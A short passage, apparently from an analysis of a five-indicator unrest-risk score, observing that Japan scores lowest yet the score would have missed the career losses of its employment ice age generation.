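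Japan scores lowest, and would under almost any weights. But the score measures the risk of unrest, and Japan had very little unrest during the employment ice age, even though a generation lost its careers. A government that waited for one of these five numbers to reach a warning level would also have missed that loss.
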